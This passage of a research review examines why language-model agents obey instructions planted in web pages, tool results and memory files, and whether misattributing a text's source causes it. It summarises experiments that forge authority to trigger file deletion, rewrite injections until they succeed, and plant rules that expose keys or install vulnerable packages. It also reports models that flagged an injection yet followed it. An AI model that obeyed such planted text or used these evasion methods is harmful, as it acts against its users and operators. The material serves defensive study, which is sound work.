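Claude Opus 5 has the second-lowest attack success rate, well below Claude Sonnet 5's, but it ranks last by the ratio. Opus 5 refused most of these tasks no matter who asked, probably because many are obviously malicious, so its low attack success rate reflects caution about the tasks more than any distinction between sources. Sonnet 5 was more willing to do what its user asked, and its behavior depended more on the source of the request.

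The ratio compares two averages, so it doesn't show whether a model accepted the same tasks both times. It is also a poor measure of harm. For a company that runs an agent, a model that refuses a dangerous task from anyone is safer than one that carries it out for a user, and only the raw success rate reflects this. The ratio is better for measuring whether a model distinguishes its user from a document.

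In the researchers' own testbed, the planted tasks are as harmless as the real ones, so refusal has little effect on the results. Without an attack, the models chose the correct tool call more than 95% of the time. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. These figures assume a threat model that favors the attacker, who can put any text into a tool result with no software filtering it.

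GPT-5.4 resisted 97.2% of the instructions in tool results in IH-Benchmark, yet in AgentDojo it carried out injected tasks almost as often as the user's tasks. The attacks differ enough to explain this gap. Most of IH-Benchmark's instructions do less to imitate a user message, so they mainly test whether a model gives a document too much authority. AgentDojo's planted text was designed to make the model mistake it for a message from the user. A model that obeyed because of this mistake would be applying the instruction hierarchy correctly, but to a source it had misidentified.

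### Continuing a transcript as another character

A model can take on a character in a document without being told to. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A model is first trained to continue all kinds of text, which requires predicting what many different people would say next. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, a chat is a transcript, and the model writes the Assistant's next line much as an author would.

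An author can also write the other characters' lines, so in Dwyer's session Claude may have continued the transcript with a plausible line for the user and then obeyed it in the Assistant's voice. That would explain why it wrote an approval at all. But nobody outside Anthropic can check this, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains.

In some experiments, a model takes on an identity from its context without being asked to role-play. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of harmless biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and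 colleagues found a related effect in the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen model families. Examples of bad behavior in one narrow area led the models to give harmful answers to harmless questions on other subjects.

These results don't show that a model would take on the persona of a character it reads about on a web page. A later study that reused the method of Berczi and colleagues describes the facts as first-person answers, so the model could have taken them for its own earlier replies. A biography that an agent fetches would normally be in the third person and labeled as tool output. No published study appears to have placed a persona in a retrieved document, asked for an ordinary task such as a summary, and measured whether the model adopted the persona. Such a study would need to compare the same biography in a user message and in a tool result, because otherwise a change in the model's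 behavior could come from the biography's content rather than its source.

### Drift from the usual character

A model can also move away from its usual character gradually. *The Assistant Axis* measures this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model answer the same questions as itself and as up to 275 other characters, such as a consultant, a poet or a ghost, and averaged its activations for each. The Assistant axis is the difference between the default average and the average for the characters the model fully played. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character.

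Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about programming or writing. They drifted away when the user described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depends mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position.

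This is mildly reassuring for an agent like Ruth's, which mostly handles mail and orders. But none of these conversations contained retrieved documents, so we don't know whether an emotional letter in a tool result would affect a model as much as the same words from its user.

Drift makes harmful replies more likely. The researchers had Qwen 3 32B play a role, then sent it a harmful request. The further its first reply had been from the Assistant end, the more often it complied. The correlations across the models were moderate, from 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone doesn't determine what a model does. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

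To limit drift, the researchers adjusted the activations *h* whenever they fell below a threshold τ on the axis *v*:

> h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If *v* has length 1, the threshold is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2*v* to bring the position back to 5. If the position is already above 5, the formula changes nothing. Applying the formula reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers, without lowering scores on tests of ability. Activations along this axis must therefore influence what the model does.

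Roles that an operator assigns can also fade. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, gave two small models occupations such as corporate lawyer or law professor and found that the models expressed these roles less and less over 30 turns. On questions outside the occupation's field, the models' activations still encoded the role, but their answers rarely expressed it fully.

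### Voicing a character and acting on its aims

If Ruth asks for a dramatic reading of an angry email that demands a cancellation, the assistant should sound angry but not cancel anything. A model that speaks as a character has adopted the character's manner of speaking, but not necessarily its beliefs and aims.

The best evidence concerns whether models adopt the beliefs of the characters they play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures, such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, then checked whether playing the character moved such claims towards "true". They also had the model state a claim in character, then challenged the claim and asked questions whose answers depended on it.

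A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it barely changed how the model represented the truth. Putting biographical facts in the context, as Berczi and colleagues had done, had the same effect. The next table shows the results for three kinds of training, which have stronger effects. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

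| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift on the probe's scale | Claims defended when challenged (%) | Claims used in later reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a character's answers | 0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| On a character's worldview and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| On harmful advice | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The last row is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Its figures come from a different set of false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

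After the lightest training, the model often retracted claims while still speaking as the character. It could sound like Darwin without treating Darwin's errors as facts. Heavier training narrowed the gap between what the model said and what it represented as true. The probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds, but the behavioral tests support the same conclusion. The result from the lightest training is the relevant one for documents, because reading a document doesn't retrain the model.

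There is less evidence about actions. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds, had models play the characters from a chosen point in the story, and compared each choice with what the model did without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept, so we can't tell from those choices whether the persona had any influence. Where the two differed, the model was usually more cautious than the character would have been, even though interviews within the story confirmed that it was still in character. The model seems to have adopted the persona's voice but followed its own habits in deciding how far to go.

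That result comes from fiction in which the researchers openly assigned the roles. In the experiments on drift and on biographical facts, the harmful replies were answers to questions, and none of the models had tools for taking actions. No one has yet tested whether a model would send an email or change an order because a character in a document would have wanted it to.

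## Whether correct attribution predicts resistance

Language models sometimes misattribute text, and they sometimes obey commands in documents. If misattribution helps cause this obedience, a model should resist a command more often when it attributes the command correctly. Researchers can look for this pattern by presenting the same command to one model in different ways, comparing one model's responses across different pages, or comparing models. The three comparisons can give different answers, just as a typist makes more mistakes when typing faster, even though fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones.

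A model can also resist a command in a document without using its source, because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues call this "attack memorization", as opposed to "role perception". A model that relies on familiarity may obey a harmless or unusually worded command, which a model that relies on the source should ignore.

### The same command in different settings

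Ye and colleagues put one command, to upload a private file, into web pages with 212 different framings and also recorded whether the agent obeyed. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores on the role probe and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The score covered only the command, whose wording never changed.

Some of the surrounding texts explicitly said that the command came from the user. That claim might have separately raised the score and made the model more likely to follow the command, so the score could have predicted success without any direct connection between the two. But the score still predicted success among the texts that made this claim, even after the researchers controlled for the source each text named. The prediction was far from perfect, since three in ten attempts in the highest-scoring group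 failed.

The same researchers found a similar pattern with imitation reasoning. Success rose from 9% among the attempts that scored lowest as reasoning to 90% among those that scored highest. The 626 attempts used 313 harmful requests, each tried once with an imitation in the model's typical reasoning style and once with an imitation in ordinary language. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between the two versions, so it doesn't show how well the score predicts success within either version.

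Yu and colleagues looked at 192 agent runs from AgentDojo, half of which had ended with the agent obeying the injection. They measured each run's position along the activation direction that had separated instructions from data in their simple prompts, without training a probe on the runs' outcomes. At layer 24, this position separated hijacked runs from resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.835, but at layers 4 to 8 it hardly separated them. As with their probes, they took the measurements just before the model acted, so by layer 24 the position may partly reflect a decision to obey.

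A model's answers about a source can match its actions even more closely, as long as the injection doesn't include directions for answering the question. Edelman and colleagues report that the two models they questioned misattributed part of a tool result if and only if that part came from an injection that had fooled them. However, they published rates for injections and clean conversations, but not separate rates for injections that the models resisted, which would be a stricter test.

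### Detecting an attack and predicting its success

A signal that an attack is present may not predict whether the attack will work. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods that read a model's internal state. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two open-weight models and 1,000 harmless prompts with the same layout. The table shows each method's AUROC for telling attacks from harmless prompts, separately for successful and failed attacks.

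| Method | What it measures | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | Resemblance to a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
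| Exposure probe | Whether the agent has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the J-lens responded more strongly to failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that obvious attacks are easy both to detect and to reject. The role probe responded more strongly to successful attacks, as we would expect if models obey text that they wrongly attribute to a higher-ranking source. The exposure probe fits this division less neatly because it also learned to detect whether an attack was present, but scored higher on successful attacks.

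The way the researchers assembled the attacks could have helped the role probe. To get enough successes, they replaced some failed attacks with versions that presented the command as authoritative, and such wording might resemble a system message. These replacements made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The role probe's advantage on successful attacks was larger on Qwen, so the replacements can't explain the whole effect.

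A probe may also learn to recognize the surrounding conversation instead of the injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined a probe on Qwen3-8B that had a perfect AUROC in the usual evaluation. That evaluation compares the moment when an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same run. The researchers replaced the injection with harmless text and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In applications that the probe had seen during training, it flagged 70% of the harmless counterparts and 98% of the harmless texts that looked like attacks. The results on user scores and hijacked runs avoid this problem because every case in them contained an attack.

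Gupta and Tembey cite the BASIS detector as further evidence that detecting an attack is different from predicting whether it will succeed. BASIS separated attacks from clean text perfectly on six models, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained directly on outcomes reached 0.953. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a similar difference inside Qwen3-4B, where a probe could detect an attack well before the layers at which changing the activations affected whether the model obeyed.

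### Pages that models flagged and followed

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow injections that they can detect. Most of the injections came from real websites. In one test, a model classified a page by whether it contained an injection. In another, the same model acted as a browsing agent, received the page as a tool result and carried out a user's task. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the agent had followed the injection.

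Fifteen models took both tests. They followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page in the detection test. Whether detection helps depends on how this percentage compares with the percentage of resisted pages that the models had flagged.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 pages with injections. It follows 100 of them, 74 of which it has flagged, and resists the other 900. These are three of the possible results:

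| Resisted pages that it flagged | Followed, among flagged pages | Followed, among missed pages |
|---|---|---|
| 810 of 900 | 74 of 884 (8%) | 26 of 116 (22%) |
| 666 of 900 | 74 of 740 (10%) | 26 of 260 (10%) |
| 540 of 900 | 74 of 614 (12%) | 26 of 386 (7%) |

The 74% figure is the same in all three cases. In the first, the model is much less likely to follow a page it has flagged. In the second, flagging makes no difference, and in the third, the model is more likely to follow flagged pages.

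Chen and colleagues show the resisted pages in a chart without counts, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Half of the pages in the detection test contained an injection, so for each model

> share of attacked pages flagged = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false alarm rate

Claude Sonnet 5 had an accuracy of 0.886 and a false alarm rate of 0.210, so it flagged about 98% of attacked pages. The average for the 15 models is about 78%. The next table slightly overstates the totals because it assumes that every model gave a usable result on all 9,175 attacked pages.

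| | Followed | Resisted (estimate) | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,182 | 99,700 | 7.6% |
| Missed | 2,853 | 26,900 | 9.6% |

On this estimate, models followed the injection slightly less often on pages they flagged than on pages they missed. But the difference depends on one weak model. Llama 3.1 8B flagged only 16% of attacked pages, and on 18.95% of attacked pages it both missed the injection and followed it. Those roughly 1,700 pages are more than half of all the cases where a model missed an injection and followed it. Without Llama, the estimated rates are about 5% for missed pages and 6% to 8% for flagged ones, which reverses the difference. The combined figures therefore can't show whether detection predicts resistance within any single model. That would require a separate table for each model.

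The detection test also measures attack recognition rather than attribution. Models received a policy describing what an attack looks like and had to say whether the page contained one, not who had written each part. The agents had no such policy and were instructed to complete every step without pausing for confirmation. The 74% figure still shows that models often fail to use an ability they have.

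### Doubt and deletion in the same reply

A model might do better if it examined the source while deciding what to do. Leong tested this with agents that could delete files. The agent's memory contained a record with a false claim of authority and an instruction to delete a directory. The agent also had a separate instruction to analyze its context first.

Leong withdrew the claim that models recognize forged authority and obey it anyway. The claim drew on results for GPT-4.1-mini, which deleted the files in 99.3% of trials. A keyword search had counted it as detecting the forgery in 98.7%. When Leong repeated the experiment with full logs, the model deleted the files in all 150 trials and the keywords appeared in every reply. In 149 replies, however, the keywords were part of a denial, such as a statement that nothing suggested a forgery. Two other models judged the replies and never agreed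 that GPT-4.1-mini had treated the claim of authority as fabricated.

Leong also ran a new version on ten models with two wordings of the instruction to analyze the context, for a total of 3,000 trials. The agents deleted the files 509 times. In only 25 of those cases did both judges find that the reply had also expressed doubt about the record. The published totals give all four combinations:

| | Deleted | Did not delete | Share that deleted |
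|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges found doubt | 25 | 2,483 | 1% |
| Other replies | 484 | 8 | 98% |

The pattern also holds within models. With one of the wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the files in 18 of the 110 replies that expressed doubt and in all 40 of the others. The difference was smaller for GPT-4.1-nano, which, with the other wording, deleted the files in 7 of the 18 replies that expressed doubt and in 128 of the other 132.

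This association is much stronger than the one in *BrowseSafe++*, but the doubt and the decision appeared in the same reply. A model that is going to refuse will usually give a reason, so the doubt may result from the decision. The wording of the instruction could also have affected both. One version ended by telling the agent to go on with the user's request, and with it GPT-4.1-mini never expressed doubt and always deleted the files. With the other version, it expressed doubt in 141 trials and deleted the files in 6. There are also effectively fewer than 25 exceptions, because they include only 12 distinct replies.

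A model's doubt does not show that it has identified a forgery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was just as suspicious of a neutral maintenance note, doubting it in all 150 trials. The judges also counted a reply as doubtful if it said only that the claim could not be verified.

The two experiments are compatible if models can recognize an attack but often don't check for one unless asked. GPT-5.4 deleted the files in all 150 trials without the instruction to analyze its context. With either version of the instruction, it expressed doubt every time and deleted nothing. But a model that recognizes an attack doesn't always act safely. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected an injection in Qwen3-8B's context. In 47.0% of these, the model explicitly recognized the risk but did nothing to guard against it.

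### Resistance to familiar attacks

If a model resists because it recognizes the source, the wording of an injected command should matter little as long as the source remains clear. Chen and colleagues tested this by having other models rewrite failed injections. A rewrite could change an injection's wording, formatting or place on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across seven agents. With up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 30.66% to 95.41%.

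Part of this rise comes from the number of attempts, because one success was enough. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent tries. But repetition is unlikely to explain the whole rise. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, success went from 4% on the first attempt to 79% within eight, whereas eight independent tries at 4% would give 28%. The rewriting must have helped, so the agent's resistance to the original attacks depended partly on how they were written. A rewrite could succeed by disguising the source or by seeming less like an attack, and the success rates can't be used to tell which.

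Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, give clearer evidence of familiarity's role. They planted rules in the files where coding agents keep project notes and users' preferences, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a rule that would have exposed a private login key. In 9 of 10 trials, it followed a rule to install an outdated software package with known security flaws; in the tenth, it noticed the flaws and refused. The first rule resembles a well-known kind of attack, while the second looks like routine project setup.

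An agent is supposed to trust these files, so correct attribution would not have given Opus a reason to resist either rule. Its refusals must have depended mainly on the content of the rules. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two rules were in different files and there were only ten trials of each. The order of the attacks also mattered. Opus followed the software rule in 7 of 10 trials when it encountered that rule first, but never when it had already encountered the rule about the login key in an earlier session. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the obvious attack made the model more suspicious of other planted text.

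Leong found a similar contrast between a forged record and a casual request. Neither Claude model deleted files when a record in its memory falsely claimed authority, but both did so in many trials when a record contained a polite request from a colleague. All ten models carried out the casual request in at least 71 of 150 trials, and six of them obeyed it more often than the forged record. Both texts came from the agent's memory, so recognizing where the text came from could not explain the difference. The casual request gave a plausible reason for the deletion, and the agents had no instruction to keep the files, so obeying it was not necessarily a mistake.

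### Comparing models

In *BrowseSafe++*, detection also predicts resistance poorly across models. In the next table, the share of attacked pages flagged is calculated with the formula above. "Flagged and followed" is a share of all the attacked pages with usable results. The last two columns come from the separate set of 1,024 tasks and count only attacks that fully achieved their goal. All figures are percentages.

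| Model | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | Flagged and followed | Original attack succeeded | Rewritten attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98 | 21 | 19.7 | 2.1 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 19 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 21 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 65.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 69 | – | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 61 | 11 | – | 2.9 | 95.0 |

Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are almost equally good at detection, yet Sonnet 5 followed the injection on about ten times as many flagged pages as GPT-5.5. Against rewritten attacks, the order reverses, and Sonnet 5 is the most resistant of the five models. The measures use different attacks and also differ in strictness. "Followed" includes any move towards the injected instruction, such as a change of tone, while the last two columns count only attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal.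 A correlation between detection and resistance could therefore depend on which measure is used.

The same problem affects studies of message roles. In the testbed built by Edelman and colleagues, the attack nearly always succeeded on five of six models, so there is almost no difference between those five for attribution to explain. On AgentDojo, the format of the tool results made a large difference. Claude Opus 5's ratio of injected to requested tasks fell from 104% to 84% when the software neutralized quotation marks and line breaks. In the default format, the attack failed on Opus 5, but GPT-5.4 still had a ratio of 87%.

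Attribution isn't a single skill. Among the models that Edelman and colleagues tested, those better at ignoring misleading content seemed worse at ignoring imitation markers, though the researchers think the true correlation is weaker than it looks. Still, ranking models on only one kind of misleading cue could misorder them on the other.

None of the studies of quotations, group conversations or nested perspectives discussed so far measured attack success, so they can't show whether models that read a novel or an email more accurately are harder to hijack. Combining scores from separate studies doesn't help much, because few models appear in both kinds of study. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, both scored between 60% and 70% on the strict version of FANToM, but rewritten attacks succeeded 65% of the time on one and 93% on the other. Two models are too few to establish a correlation,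 and FANToM tests whether models can track who heard something rather than who said it.

### A test across models

To find out whether correct attribution predicts resistance, researchers would have to test the same models on both. For the attribution questions, they should use new emails and stories, so that no model could have memorized the answers, and present these texts as tool results. They should separately score quotations without a named speaker, reports within reports, and message roles with misleading cues, since a model may be good at one and bad at another.

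The planted tasks should be harmless, and each model should also receive them directly from its user. Some injections should openly come from the document's author, and others should imitate the user. Better attribution would probably help mainly against the imitations.

A simple way to analyze the results is a logistic regression. For model *i* and planted task *j*, let *p* be the probability that the model carries out the task:

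> log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = αⱼ + β·Aᵢ + γ·Cᵢ + δ·Sᵢ + ε·Uᵢⱼ

Here α accounts for some tasks being more tempting than others, *A* is the model's attribution score, *C* is its general capability, *S* is its rate of refusing well-known attacks, and *U* is how often it does the same task for its user. The other Greek letters are weights that the researchers estimate from the data. β is negative if better attribution goes with more resistance. Suppose *A* is in units of 10 percentage points and β is −0.5. A model that obeys half the time would then obey about 38% of the time with an attribution score 10 points higher.

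The formula has to include general capability because larger models tend to do better on reading tests and may also resist more attacks for other reasons. A mathematics or programming score would partly account for this. A better check is a reading test of similar difficulty that involves no speakers, such as tracking which box contains which object. If that test predicted resistance just as well, attribution would have no special importance.

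Safety training is harder to control for. Training a model to resist injections may also improve its attribution, and that improvement may be why the training works. Controlling for all the effects of safety training would then hide the connection between attribution and resistance. *S* therefore measures only the refusal of well-known attacks, although even that score will partly reflect attribution. Comparing versions of one base model with different safety training would help, because they would share most of their general ability.

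The test would also need many models. A simple correlation has to exceed about 0.63 with 10 models, or about 0.31 with 40, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Models from one company share data and training methods, so 40 models from five companies provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would.

The same experiment could fill in the missing table for each model. Just before the agent acts, researchers would copy the conversation. In one copy, they would ask who wrote the planted command, wording the question several ways, and in the other they would let the agent continue. The question could not affect the action, and both results would come from the same context. Researchers could then count how often each model obeyed planted commands when it attributed them correctly and when it did not.

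## What happens when the perceived source is changed

To test whether models obey planted commands because they mistake the source, researchers have to change the perceived source, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the model still obeys. Correlations alone can't establish that cause. Researchers have tried rewriting text, editing activations and redesigning the input, but it is hard to change the perceived source without changing something else.

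### Rewording the text

Ye and colleagues tested six models with passages that imitated a model's own reasoning and argued for carrying out a harmful request. The models almost never complied with the requests alone, but they complied about 60% of the time when an imitation was added to the user's message. When the passages made the same argument in ordinary language, compliance fell from 61% to 10%.

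The wording therefore mattered far more than the quality of the argument. Imitations with absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those with plausible ones. If the models had read the passages as someone else's argument, they should have rejected the absurd ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the passages for their own reasoning and acted on the conclusions without checking them.

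Rewording can change more than the apparent source, though. The new version may be longer, more hesitant or vaguer about the decision to comply. It may also lose phrases that usually came right before a helpful answer in training. Those phrases could prompt a model to comply even if it correctly represented them as part of the user's message, and the quality of the argument wouldn't matter in that case either. Charles Ye has since acknowledged that rewording changes many things at once, which makes other explanations hard to exclude. A better test would use several rewrites of each passage that differ in style but match in length and in how firmly they endorse the request.

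### Steering and patching

Researchers can also leave the text alone and edit the model's activations. In steering, they add a chosen direction *v* to the activations *h*:

> h′ = h + α·v

The number α sets the strength of the change. If *v* represented "this is my own reasoning", adding it should make the model treat a passage more like its own reasoning, and subtracting it should do the reverse. In patching, researchers run the model on two texts and copy activations from one run into the other. For example, they might copy the activations for a reworded passage into the run on the original imitation. If those activations represent the perceived source, and that perception affects the model's response, the model should now refuse.

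Steering and patching experiments both need controls. When steering has no effect, either the direction doesn't matter or the steering is too weak. A positive control tests for the second possibility by steering along a direction that should change the model's behavior. When patching has an effect, researchers need to check that a random change of equal size doesn't have the same effect.

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, described trying both methods on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card. The experiment used 16 harmful requests, each with an imitation of the model's reasoning and a reworded version. Before any editing, the imitations succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded versions 25%, which replicated the main effect of rewording.

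Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the probe's score but hardly affected what the model did. Steering raised the reworded passages' reasoning score to about 0.93, as high as that of the imitations, but they still succeeded only 25% of the time. Mogford at first took this as evidence that the probe is like a thermometer, which measures a fever without causing it.

The positive control then failed. Mogford steered along the average difference between the activations of successful and refused attempts. Pushing the reworded passages towards compliance lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, and pushing the imitations towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. With 16 requests, these are drops of one and two requests. The setup couldn't reliably change the model's behavior even along a direction chosen for that purpose, so its failure along the reasoning direction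 is not informative, and Mogford withdrew the conclusion.

Patching the reworded passages' activations into the runs on the imitations lowered success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of equal size lowered it just as much, so the effect was not specific to those activations. Mogford also swapped only the part of the activations that the role probe reads. That part was too small to have an effect by itself, and amplifying it worked no better than amplifying a random part by the same amount.

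Complying with these requests may depend on an internal state that is easily disrupted, so almost any large disturbance would make the model refuse. A fall in compliance is therefore weak evidence that the perceived source matters. A rise would be better evidence, because random damage is unlikely to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

Mogford gives two other reasons to suspect that role confusion accompanies obedience without causing it, but neither is strong evidence. The first is that about 95% of the difference between the two versions' activations lies outside the part the probe reads. But two wordings of a passage differ in many ways, so we would expect most of the difference to have nothing to do with roles, and a small component can still have a large effect. The second is that the probe's score stopped predicting success once style was held fixed. But with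 only 16 requests in each style, a moderate relationship between score and success could easily have gone unnoticed.

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that this model can reliably distinguish its own writing from people's, and that steering can make it accept or deny having written a text. This shows that steering can change perceived authorship in this model, but not that a model is more likely to act on a text it wrongly accepts as its own.

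### The stated source as an instrument

In a comment on Mogford's post, Ye accepts that the probe's directions only measure role perception and don't cause it. The original team had also tried steering, with promising first results that turned out not to be robust. But Ye argues that the paper's causal claim doesn't depend on steering, and that its best support is the experiment that placed the same command in web pages with 212 different framings. Ye interprets that experiment using instrumental variables, a method from economics.

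Suppose we want to know whether a fitness class lowers blood pressure. People who attend may be healthier to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would mislead. But if the organizers send invitations at random, and an invitation affects blood pressure only by getting people to attend, we can calculate the effect of the class:

> effect of attending = difference in outcome between invited and uninvited ÷ difference in attendance

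If invitations to a class raise attendance by 30 percentage points and lower average blood pressure by 3 units, the class lowers blood pressure by an average of 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 units for the people who attend because of the invitation. In Ye's argument, the framing is the instrument, like the invitation, while role confusion corresponds to attendance and uploading the private file is the outcome, like blood pressure. Nobody can observe role confusion directly, so the probe's user score stands in for it.

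The method works only if the framing changes the perceived source. The evidence for this is good, since the framings with the highest user scores all named the user. The framing must also be unrelated to anything else that influences the outcome. The researchers placed the framings in randomly chosen web pages, so the pages' content can't explain the pattern. But the framings differed in layout and separators as well as in the source they named, and those differences could also have affected the outcome.

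The most doubtful assumption is that the framing affects obedience only by changing the perceived source. A statement that the command comes from the user might convince the model that the user has approved it, even if the model still represents the text as part of a web page. The model's mistake would then be about the command's authority. The framing could also just make the command more noticeable. Commands don't have to look like the user's to succeed, since the agents in Leong's experiments often deleted files because a colleague politely asked them to.

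Suppose that naming the user raises both the user score and the success rate by 30 points. By the formula, each point of role confusion adds one point of success. But if 20 of the 30 points of added success come from the model treating the command as approved by the user, the true effect of role confusion is only a third as large. The measured scores and success rates would be the same in both cases.

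Ye argues that no such confound is plausible, because it would have to respond to genuine role labels when the text stays the same, respond to a stated source, and influence obedience, and anything that did all three would be role perception or a component of it. But a framing could affect the user score and obedience separately, without any single internal state meeting all three conditions.

Ye and colleagues found that the user score predicted success even among framings that named the same source. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but holding the named source constant also removes the variation that was supposed to serve as the instrument. The remaining differences between framings come from details such as layout, which could also affect obedience directly.

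The dispute is partly about what "role perception" means. The term could cover any state that role labels influence and that makes a model more willing to obey. A belief that the user approved the command would then count, and the claim would be very hard to refute. If the term instead means representing who wrote the text, the experiment hasn't isolated it. Researchers could test this narrower claim with framings that say the user approved the command but someone else wrote it. If these framings raised obedience without raising the user score, the assumption would be false.

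### Swapping a single direction

Yu and colleagues had more success with patching. They used 100 pairs of requests to Qwen-2.5-7B, in which one request asked about the weather and the other for a calculation, and the model had to name the right tool. They patched the activations just before the model answered. Besides copying the whole state, they tried copying only its coordinate along the direction *d* that had separated instructions from data in their earlier prompts:

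> h′ = h + d·⟨d, h_donor − h⟩

In an example where *d* is the first of two axes, *h* is (1, 4) and the donor's activations are (6, 2), the patch replaces the first number in *h* with the donor's, which gives (6, 4). The complementary patch keeps the first number in *h* and copies the rest from the donor, which gives (1, 2). The table shows the percentage of cases in which each patch switched the model to the other tool.

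| Layer | Whole state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 100 | 82 | 4 |
| 20 | 100 | 96 | 6 |
| 22 | 100 | 98 | 7 |

Unlike Mogford's patches, these were both strong and specific. But they don't show that changing the perceived source changes what a model does, because both requests in a pair are genuine instructions from the user and differ only in the tool. If the direction only distinguished instructions from data, the two requests should have had similar coordinates along it, and swapping those coordinates should have changed little. The swaps had a strong effect, so by layer 18 the direction must also carry information about which tool the model is about to name.

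In actual attacks, editing along this direction had little effect. On a set of AgentDojo tasks in the messaging program Slack, injections succeeded 34.6% of the time without editing and about as often with it. Editing along a direction computed from the difference between hijacked and resisted runs lowered the rate to 21.2%. Yu and colleagues also copied the whole state from hijacked runs into resisted ones. This raised attack success to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% for a random direction, so random damage can't easily explain the rise.

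These edits show that late activations influence whether a model obeys, but not that those activations represent the source. The decision to obey may already be present in a state copied from a hijacked run, or in a direction chosen because it separates hijacked runs from resisted ones. The directions also transferred poorly between types of attack. One computed for attacks through an agent's stored memory lowered the success rate of those attacks from 62.4% to 18.5% but had little effect on attacks through tool output. A general representation of who is speaking should have helped against both.

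The weak effect of the role direction doesn't refute Ye and colleagues either, because the direction came from prompts that varied a command's role in the task rather than its message label.

### Building the source into the input

Nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model represents the perceived source, so some researchers have given models a source signal that they can control. A signal that a document can't imitate might also protect a model better than training it on more examples of attacks, since training Qwen3.5-27B to resist one misleading cue barely helped it resist another.

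The simplest method is to mark untrusted text in the prompt. In spotlighting, the application puts visible delimiters around this text, and the model has to infer their meaning from the prompt. Warnings can help too, as they did with Grok 4.20. As a baseline for ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues used stronger marking, putting special tokens around the instructions and the data and telling the model which was which. Averaged over six models, attacks on this baseline still succeeded 15% of the time on two tests and 45% on two others. Without an unmarked model trained the same way, we can't tell how much the markers helped.

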